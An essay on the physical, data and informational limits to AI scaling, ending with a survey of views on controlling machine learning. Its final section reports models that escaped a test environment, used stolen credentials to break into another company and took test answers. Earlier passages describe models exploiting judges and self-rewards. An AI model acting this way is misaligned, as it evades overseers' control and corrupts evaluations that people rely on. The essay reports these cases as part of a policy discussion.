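Most of these constraints are delays, which postpone growth without limiting how far it can go. If computation grows fourfold a year and every project opens two years late, the world has a sixteenth of the planned computation at any given date, but computation still grows at the same rate. A persistent shortage of grid connections is more serious because it can lower the growth rate. A ceiling is a level that growth can never exceed.

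In its 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI considered power, chip manufacturing, data and latency, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is nearly 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 used. In later work with the energy research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4–16 GW. Gillett puts peak demand at Stargate in Texas, one of the largest AI sites under construction, at 1.2 GW.

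Latency could limit the size of individual training runs even if more power were available. Updates to the weights must happen one after another, and each takes a minimum time because data has to travel between chips. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that this will limit runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹. If runs reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach that wall a little over three years later. Developers might raise the limit by using much more data in each update, so that a run needs fewer updates.

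A constraint on current technology is not necessarily a lasting limit. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk described a scenario in which memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, limited growth in training computation to threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. In that scenario GPT-5 would have arrived in 2040. OpenAI released it in 2025, though a model's name is weak evidence of how much computation went into it. The article also described faster scenarios and ways around the limit, such as stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often.

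### The minimum energy of a calculation

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and physics sets a minimum for some operations. The reason is a connection between information and entropy. A physical system that could be in any of W equally likely states has entropy

S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in two states, 0 or 1, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state is then possible, and its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. The cell has lost k ln 2 of entropy.

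Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains this in terms of information. The laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state, so the erased information has to go somewhere. It ends up in microscopic motion that no one can observe, such as the random movement of molecules. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. This must be at least k ln 2, so

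Q ≥ kT ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could become. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one 8-bit number loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude.

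Today's chip technology will probably stop improving long before that. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all current processors. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and even a simple 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors.

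The wires between transistors are an even bigger problem, because charging them takes about four times as much energy as switching the transistors, at the midpoints of Ho and colleagues' ranges. Each signal requires charging a wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors can sit closer together, which shortens the wires, but the energy needed per centimetre at a given voltage has barely changed since 2007. Engineers can reduce the voltage, but below about 0.1 volts the transistors would probably be too unreliable to be useful.

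Their central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. That estimate could be off by a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. The efficiency of graphics chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

The limit would also affect the price of computation. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became much cheaper but could not become more efficient, electricity would eventually make up most of the cost, and computation could get cheaper only if electricity did.

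### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. An output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses the information about which pair it received. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing because the output determines the input. In principle, a NOT gate doesn't have to give off any heat. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), logically reversible operations like NOT, run on suitable circuits, are the only way round the limit.

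A reversible computer can still calculate AND if it keeps the inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, X, Y and Z, and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts as 0, it ends as X AND Y. Applying the gate again restores the original Z, so no information is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations are enough for any computation. A reversible circuit could draw energy from a battery for each operation and return it afterwards.

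Even a reversible computer's finite memory eventually fills up with intermediate results. The computer then has to reverse the steps that produced them or erase them and use at least the energy that Landauer's limit requires. Correcting errors also uses energy, because the computer has to erase the information about what went wrong. Lloyd notes that engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones, but Ho and colleagues left such designs out of their estimate because they are very difficult to implement in digital CMOS. The limit of 6.5 orders of magnitude is therefore not absolute, but going beyond it would require a kind of chip that no one yet makes at scale.

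### How many orders of magnitude remain

Forethought also estimated the room for growth in software and chip production, the other two feedback loops. It set aside regulation and other human constraints, and described the result as a rough research note.

| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | How Forethought arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | Comparison with how efficiently people learn, plus possible improvements on the brain |
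| Chip technology | about 6 | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production, Earth | about 5 | AI takes 10–30% of electricity, and solar power multiplies energy capture by 3,000 |
| Chip production, space | about 9 more | Solar collectors capture all the Sun's output |

The software figure is the least certain. Forethought assumed that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning, and projected that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, the brain would be five orders of magnitude more efficient. People also spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution probably did not find the best possible learning algorithm. Forethought added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for reasons like these, and took the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 15.

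Both steps are open to question. The comparison counts only what a brain does in one lifetime, but evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. A model that starts from random weights may need a good deal of computation just to reach the same starting point. The extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude depend mostly on judgement, and they account for more than half of the total.

The production figures are easier to check, but reaching them would require an enormous amount of construction. Increasing the world's energy capture 3,000-fold would mean using about a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, including what falls on the oceans. People would probably object to the construction long before it reached that scale.

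Adding the estimates gives 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all the energy of the Sun. An order of magnitude is about 3.32 doublings, so 23 orders are 76 doublings and 32 are 106. If effective compute doubles every 5.2 months, or grows about fivefold a year, they last

76.4 × 5.2 months ≈ 33 years
106.3 × 5.2 months ≈ 46 years

The table shows how the time depends on the growth rate.

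| Room | 2.5-fold a year | Fivefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (software only) | 30 years | 17 years | 12 years |
| 18 (software and chip technology) | 45 years | 26 years | 18 years |
| 23 (all three, on Earth) | 58 years | 33 years | 23 years |
| 32 (all three, with the whole Sun) | 80 years | 46 years | 32 years |

Errors in the estimated ceiling have little effect on when growth would end. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 17 months, so if Forethought's total were too high by a factor of 100,000, growth would end seven years earlier. Faster growth would make a bigger difference, because an intelligence explosion could reach the same ceiling in a few years.

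Simply adding the figures ignores the fact that the three sources would run out at different times. Suppose AI's electricity use keeps growing by 50% a year, algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and the efficiency of chips doubles every 2.7 years. Effective compute would then grow nearly sixfold a year. Software would reach its limit after about 25 years and power on Earth after 28, while chips could keep improving for another quarter of a century. Once software stopped improving, growth would fall to about twofold a year. On these assumptions, physics allows two or three decades of growth at roughly the present pace, followed by a slower period.

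### Energy growth on a finite planet

Energy demand that starts at D₀ and grows exponentially at a rate r reaches a limit L when D₀eʳᵗ = L, so

t = k/r, where k = ln(L/D₀)

Here k is a number that depends on how far away the limit is. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) use this to argue that AI could bring distant limits much closer by raising the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. At five times the growth rate, demand would reach any limit in a fifth of the time.

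Their most striking example is waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space, and the planet has to get hotter to radiate more. Nachtrieb and Smith define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which heat from sources such as fossil fuels and nuclear fusion would bring the surface to the boiling point of water. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, puts k at about 10 for this limit. Growth at 3% a year would reach it in about 330 years, and growth at 15% in 67. Life would become impossible at much lower temperatures, but at 15% growth that would not be many years earlier, because waste heat would grow tenfold in the last 15 years.

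The physicist Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, made a similar calculation in 2022. In the simplest version, Earth's temperature T satisfies

absorbed sunlight + P₀eʳᵗ = 4πR²σT⁴

where P₀ is the energy people now use per second, R is Earth's radius and σ is a physical constant. After adding an allowance for greenhouse gases, Murphy found that energy growth of 2.3% a year, close to the historical rate, would bring the surface to boiling point in just over 400 years. He meant this as an illustration of how absurd it is to extrapolate such growth, and pointed out that it has already been weakening for 50 years.

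Nachtrieb and Smith's arithmetic is sound, but their figure of 67 years applies only if all energy use grows by 15% a year. A k of 10 means a 22,000-fold increase. That is about the increase needed to reach the limit from the whole world's energy use, but data centres, which consume less than 2% of the world's electricity, would need a larger one. If only data centres kept growing at 15%, they would take slightly more than a century to reach the same limit. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) reports that total electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025 and forecasts growth of 3.8% in 2027.

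*The Kelvin Limit* also quotes a projection by Nachtrieb and Smith that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They put AI's share at 1.5% in 2024, so that date seems to require other use to stay nearly constant. If other use grew by 3% a year, AI would match it around 2060. Solar power would avoid most of the waste heat, because Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. But in Nachtrieb and Smith's model, demand growing at 15% a year exceeds the renewable energy available on Earth after about 60 years.

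### The absolute bounds

Even a perfect computer in space could perform only a finite number of operations per second. Quantum mechanics requires a system with average energy E to take at least πħ/2E to change to a completely distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the maximum total rate unchanged.

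Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, the laptop would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²) and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵. If that figure doubled every 5.2 months, it would reach Lloyd's limit in about 51 years.

No one is likely to build such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, removing the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus, and put its maximum at about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is far lower, but still 25 orders of magnitude above the speed of a current chip.

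Memory has a limit too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

where k is Boltzmann's constant again and c is the speed of light. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this to bits. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the laptop is only 2 × 10³¹, because ordinary systems stay far below the bound and only black holes reach it. But a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it could store just 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

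Physicists still disagree about exactly when Bekenstein's bound holds. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes it as a conjecture and gives counterexamples that depend on how energy and radius are defined. For example, quantum fields confined to a small region can have negative energy, which would make the bound negative. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein argues that the bound applies to complete systems, including whatever confines the fields, and analyses several supposed counterexamples. The dispute makes little difference to whether growth can last for ever, because Lloyd's estimate of the laptop's memory is finite even without the bound.

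A civilisation could use more matter, but the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much it can ever reach. Distant galaxies are receding so fast that light sent from here will never reach them. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagined machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, converting all the matter they met into energy and beaming it home. The expansion of space would weaken the beams. The most anyone could collect this way is about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

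The accelerating expansion also fills space with extremely faint radiation, so a computer cannot stay colder than a certain temperature without spending energy on cooling. Dividing the total energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most that could ever be processed in one place. Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years, which is about 400 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. AI training already uses far more than one bit and has been growing faster. If training runs started at GPT-4's size and doubled every 5.2 months, and each FLOP counted as one bit, a single run would exceed the limit in less than 140 years.

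Reversible computing is the obvious way to escape a limit based on kT ln 2. In an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman accepted that, under certain assumptions, nearly heat-free machines could perform infinitely many computations with finite energy. But they argued that a conscious being would have to observe its surroundings and, because its memory was finite, erase old memories, both of which produce heat. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports the physicist Freeman Dyson's reply that life could still continue for ever if it used analogue computers. But computing for ever, even if that is possible, is much easier than growing exponentially for ever, because a machine could keep running without getting faster.

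The speed of light rules out endless exponential growth even in a universe whose expansion isn't accelerating, as *Natural Boundaries of Exponential Grow*, a post to an internet mailing list, explains. A civilisation that expands at light speed in every direction occupies a sphere of radius ct after time t. The sphere's volume, and therefore the matter and energy in it, grows in proportion to t³. Exponential demand grows as eᵃᵗ, which eventually exceeds any multiple of t³ for any positive a. Better technology cannot close the gap for ever, because there is a limit to how much each kilogram of matter can compute.

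Exponentially growing demand would outrun expansion at the speed of light within a few centuries. If the volume a civilisation needs grows at a rate a, its radius R grows at a third of that rate, so its edge moves outwards at aR/3. That speed reaches the speed of light when R = 3c/a, which is 100 light years for growth of 3% a year. Singularity Weblog's *Limiting Factors* counts about 15,000 stars within that distance. Demand that starts at one star would reach 15,000 stars after about 320 years. At 15% a year, the critical radius is only 20 light years, and demand outgrows light-speed expansion after about 32 years. From then on, resources could grow at best with the cube of time, and each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before.

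## Limits of information: what a machine can learn without new evidence

Physical limits allow decades of further growth in computation, but a model also needs data, and more chips do not produce new observations. If the supply of data stops growing, how much more can a model learn by reasoning from the data it already has?

### The stock of human text

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote and put online. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of this text exists, measured in tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and predicts, each about 0.8 of an English word. Google's index contains roughly 250 billion pages, each page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and there are about four bytes to a token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated the total at 510 trillion tokens,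 with a 95% confidence interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Villalobos and Ho, who worked at Epoch AI, judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates, but that training on the same text several times could be as useful as having up to five times as much text. After both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

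In 2024 the largest training sets contained around 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would pass 300 trillion after about four years, so the median forecast was that developers would be using the whole stock by 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train models on much more text than is optimal for their size, which they often do because smaller models are cheaper to run.

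Finding more text would not help for long. At 2.4-fold annual growth, even a stock ten times as large would last less than three years longer. Private messages and closed social media might delay the limit by a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write isn't promising either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

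The data limit would arrive at about the same time as the limits on power and chips. When a developer divides computation efficiently between a larger model and more text, the amount of text grows with the square root of computation. By this rule, the whole stock of text is enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 is four times as large, so it would need twice that stock.

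Developers began looking for other sources well before the forecast dates. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it. Elon Musk has since claimed that developers have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has claimed that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because developers have often kept the size of their training sets secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

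Developers have also turned to synthetic data and verifiable rewards. In November 2026, METR saw no evidence that data would significantly limit Anthropic over the next 12 months. The early end of the forecast range has therefore arrived without an obvious slowdown. If progress now depends on data that models generate, it matters whether that data can contain anything new.

### Why processing cannot add facts

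A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule this out. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data someone has collected about it, and Y anything computed from X without looking at the world again. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Nothing computed from the data can reveal more about W than the data already did.

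For example, let W be a coin's chance of landing heads, and let X be the results of 100 flips. If the coin is roughly fair, the estimate of W from X has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A computer could use the estimate to simulate a million more flips, but averaging them would only give back the same estimate. To halve the error, someone has to flip the real coin another 300 times.

A language model's output depends on its training data, its instructions and random numbers unrelated to the world. The argument against synthetic data is that this output can't contain information about the world that its inputs lacked, so a model that trains on it should gain nothing.

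Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that similar reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In one branch of information theory, the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method fit in a short program, so by this measure the trained network contains very little information. Yet it played better than any person, and storing what it had learned took megabytes.

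### What a limited learner gains by computing

These results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A 600-digit number that is the product of two primes determines those primes, so such an observer would learn nothing from being told them. An observer with limited computing power would learn something that might have taken centuries to work out.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for learners with limited computing power, called epiplexity. Take some data X and a limit T on running time. Each program P that meets the limit assigns probabilities to the possible data, and the best one, P*, minimises

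|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. A longer program is worthwhile only if it shortens that description by at least as many bits as it adds to the program. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner can extract. The other term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the learner still can't predict.

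A string of alternating zeros and ones has low entropy and low epiplexity. Random noise has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. So does the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, even though a short program produced it, because no learner with realistic computing power can find the pattern.

No one can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough method is to plot a network's prediction error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. The area is large if the error keeps falling for a long time, which suggests that the network is learning a lot of structure.

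They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that update at every step according to their own state and those of their two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly because there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random data. With rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving with more computation. The three programs were almost identical and used the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn.

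Even reordering data can change what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position placed before the moves. These models predicted less accurately than models trained on the usual order, but they learned more structure. The researchers suggest that working backwards forced the models to develop a better understanding of the board.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for any particular task. Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that a learner that has a simulator's code may learn very little from its output.

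None of this contradicts the data-processing inequality. AlphaZero could work out excellent strategy from the rules because the rules determine which moves are good. They don't determine which openings were popular in last year's tournaments, so AlphaZero could not have worked that out from them.

The axioms of mathematics already determine what follows from them, as the rules of chess do. In 2026, AI systems solved several long-standing open problems, and the proof-checking program Lean verified some of the proofs. This is good evidence that computation alone can add a great deal of knowledge, at least where the starting assumptions determine the answer.

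### Model collapse

Training on synthetic data can also make models worse. In experiments published in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. According to a summary by Villalobos and colleagues, the models lost information about the original human text and their output became more uniform and less realistic, an effect researchers call model collapse.

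In the coin example, suppose each generation simulates 100 flips using the previous generation's estimate, makes a new estimate from them, and discards the older data. Each chance error carries into the next generation. For a fair coin, the standard error grows from 5 percentage points to about 15 after ten generations and 40 after a hundred. Eventually the estimate reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, because every simulated flip then lands the same way.

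Rare things tend to disappear first. If one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and the next model trains on a thousand generated documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them will mention it. If none do, no later model in the series can learn about it.

Keeping the original data prevents the collapse in this example. If every generation uses the 100 real flips together with all the simulated ones so far, each new batch is a smaller share of the total and does less damage. The variance of the estimate is then at most

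(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original value, so the standard error never exceeds 6.4 percentage points, however many generations there are. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which mixing human and generated data reduced the problem in real models. But the error in the coin example never falls below the original 5 points either. Keeping real data protects what the models know about the coin without adding to it.

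Later studies found a similar problem when models supply their own rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues, describes a method in which a model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for agreeing with its most common answer. Performance often improves at first, probably because the majority answer is usually better than a single attempt. With longer training, performance can collapse as the model learns to give consistent answers instead of correct ones.

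In another system, the model that judged answers was trained on its own majority verdicts until it marked everything correct. Its developers limited this problem by also testing the model on questions that a program could check. Yang and colleagues also found in experiments that models that generated their own supervision improved, but levelled off below models trained with correct answers from outside.

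### Why some fields escape

A reliable checker makes synthetic data much more useful. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, its typical attempt is useless for training, and a majority vote would probably pick a common mistake. But if a checker discards the 999 failures, it leaves a solution far better than the model's usual work, and training on that solution makes similar ones more likely. The model can improve from its own output because the checker doesn't share the model's errors.

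A model can also write its own problems. Yang and colleagues describe systems that reward the problem-writer according to

p(1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and highest when it succeeds half the time. As the solver improves, the problems therefore have to get harder. These systems still tend to repeat familiar types of problem, and some developers counter this by basing new problems on outside documents.

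Even in mathematics and programming, checking has limits. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A program can pass every test and still fail in cases the tests don't cover. Training also can't reward a solution that the model never produces. Yang and colleagues report mixed evidence on how much this matters. Some training made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve, while longer training extended that range on some difficult programming tasks.

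Most other work has no such checker. An open-ended question may have several good answers, and their quality can depend on the reader or on consequences years later. Developers often use a second model as the judge, but the model in training then learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Some judges have rewarded answers that consisted only of punctuation. Accepting bad answers generally does more damage than rejecting good ones, because it can teach the model the wrong thing, while rejecting good answers mostly slows learning.

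People also struggle to learn from experience in some fields. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters developed real expertise, but clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers performed poorly despite their experience. This is partly because some fields give better feedback than others. A weather forecaster faces much the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. This suggests the difficulty lies partly in the fields themselves, so better training methods may not remove it.

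### A ladder of human supervision

Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels, according to what people still have to supply while the model learns.

| Level | What the training process supplies | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Attempts at tasks | Tasks, with an answer or judgement for each |
| L1 | Scores from a reusable judge | Tasks, and the criteria behind the judge |
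| L2 | Feedback from the model's confidence, agreement between answers, or outcomes such as winning a game | Most tasks and environments |
| L3 | New tasks and environments as well | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions |
| L4 | Feedback, tasks and environments that adapt together as the model improves | Intentions, safety constraints and independent oversight |

The ladder classifies training by who or what supervises it, not by how capable the model is. A mathematics problem with a human-written answer belongs to L0 even if a program does the checking, because a person has to write another answer for every new problem. Training on human preferences is partly L0, because people make the comparisons, and partly L1, because a model learns to predict them.

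No existing system has fully reached L4. Those that come closest still depend on game rules, software or objectives that people fixed in advance. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess without human games but was given the rules.

Yang and colleagues argue that some evidence must stay outside the training process even at the highest levels. It could come from occasional tests that run the model's code, a fixed judge from a different model family, or expert audits. Otherwise the model and its judge could drift together, and the reward would keep rising while real performance stayed flat or fell. This evidence can be sparse, so people don't need to approve every answer. Developers who want their models to keep improving therefore have a practical reason to preserve some independent checks.

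### Questions that only experiments can answer

Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it. The computer scientist Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, likewise thinks that experiments are generally necessary, except in mathematics and parts of physics. Progress could still continue for a while without new observations, because existing data probably contain a great deal that no one has noticed, and a learner with more computing power could find more of it. But when two theories fit all the existing data equally well, more computation can't show which is true.

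Experiments can also take a long time. However quickly AI can design a trial and analyse the results, following patients for five years still takes five years. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time for any feedback loop that depends on the trial. More laboratories can run more experiments at once, but this helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Some questions also need a minimum number of observations. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, researchers have to treat about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A good enough theory of the body might predict the reaction without a trial, but someone would still have to gather the evidence for the theory.

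This limit seems less serious for AI research than for medicine, because most experiments in AI are computations, which faster chips can speed up.

### Problems that get exponentially harder

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement has an initial error ε, the error after time t is roughly εeᵏᵗ, where k is a constant. A forecast is useful until this reaches the largest tolerable error, Δ, so

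t = (1/k) ln(Δ/ε)

If a forecast's error doubles every two days, measurements that are ten times as precise extend the forecast by less than a week. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, so the forecast's range grows only linearly as precision grows exponentially.

Sotala discusses the argument that extra intelligence eventually brings little benefit because longer forecasts often need exponentially more measurements. The limits are real, but Sotala replies that people may still be far from them. A chaotic system can also have stable statistics. Finzi and colleagues note that a learner that can't predict such a system's exact state may still learn how often different states occur, much as a climate model can describe typical summers without forecasting the weather on a particular day.

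Other problems are exponentially hard even with perfect information. Choosing the best combination from n items can mean checking up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so each additional item doubles the work. A computer that could check every combination of 60 items would need its power doubled 76 times to check every combination of 136 items. Those doublings amount to about 23 orders of magnitude, which is all the growth in effective compute that Forethought thought possible with energy captured on Earth.

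Checking every combination is rarely the best method, though. Dietterich observes that virtually all interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard, meaning they belong to a class of problems for which every known method takes exponential time in some cases. Progress comes from finding structure that makes particular cases easier. Dietterich argues that an intelligence explosion would require machines to keep finding such structure, and he thinks few computer scientists would say their field has run out of structure to find.

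Dietterich's 2015 list of hard problems included game strategy and theorem proving, which are among the fields where AI has since made the most progress. The need for exponential computation in the worst case has therefore been a poor guide to where AI would stall, but it remains a strong reason to doubt that more computing power alone will solve every problem.

### A proposed speed limit on learning

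Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, proposes a more general limit, based on how far training has to move a model. Because training starts from random weights, it could produce many different models. Let q₀ be the probability distribution over possible weights before training, and q₁ the distribution afterwards. The proposed limit is

Σ ≥ W₂(q₀, q₁)²

where W₂, called the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the probability has to move, and Σ is the total cost of moving it. This version treats the whole of training as one unit of time. If training takes τ units instead, the right-hand side becomes W₂²/τ, so making the same change in half the time doubles the minimum cost.

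Okanohara proves this for an idealised form of training, in which the weights move smoothly towards lower error while random noise disturbs them. The limit's importance for real training runs is still conjecture. Okanohara calls Σ "entropy production", but it is a geometric quantity, not physical heat, so it can't be converted into joules as Landauer's limit can. The limit also applies to the path that training takes, not to how good the final model can be. Okanohara expects an inefficient path to make training unstable or hard to reproduce, which developers might be able to test. The theory doesn't yet predict when, or at what level of ability, learning would have to slow down.

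## Views on who should control machine learning, and what control consists of

Physics and a shortage of data may eventually slow machine learning, but at a time nobody has chosen. People disagree about whether to intervene sooner. Some want outside limits on what learning systems receive. Others think developers can stay in charge by using AI to supervise AI. A third group thinks imposed control is unnecessary or would do more harm than good.

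### Limiting what a learning system receives

Dietterich argued in 2015 that an intelligence explosion would not happen by accident. It would require a system that repeats four steps:

1. It conducts experiments, so that it can go beyond what people already know.
2. It discovers structure in the world that makes hard reasoning problems easier.
3. It uses these discoveries to design new computing devices and algorithms.
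4. It gives the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process.

Dietterich thought only the last step was dangerous. The others produce knowledge and designs, which people can study before deciding how to use them. He also considered regulating the design step, but expected this to be hard to enforce. He thought it would be much easier to limit a new device's resources, because engineers do this every day in testing. He thought the idea of a devious system persuading people to give it more resources made for great science fiction.

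Dietterich's limit is attractive because people can withhold resources from a system before they understand it. But it was easier to defend in 2015, when hardly any AI systems designed algorithms. Systems can also take resources that no one has granted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models then used stolen credentials to break into the company Hugging Face and take the test answers. Dietterich's limit now depends on computer security as well as on what people decide to grant.

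The mathematician Norbert Wiener had explained much earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), why people might need to set limits in advance. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but thought they might do so long after it had finished its task. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener compared the human supervisor to a driver who reacts too late and hits a wall. He also imagined the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, who goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. He concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is what they really want.

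In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that automated research could speed up AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it. By one count on the day of publication, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They wanted the option of slowing down later, not an immediate slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this far too mild, because he did not expect security measures or oversight to contain a superintelligence that was improving itself.

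The calls became stronger in September. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, and wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

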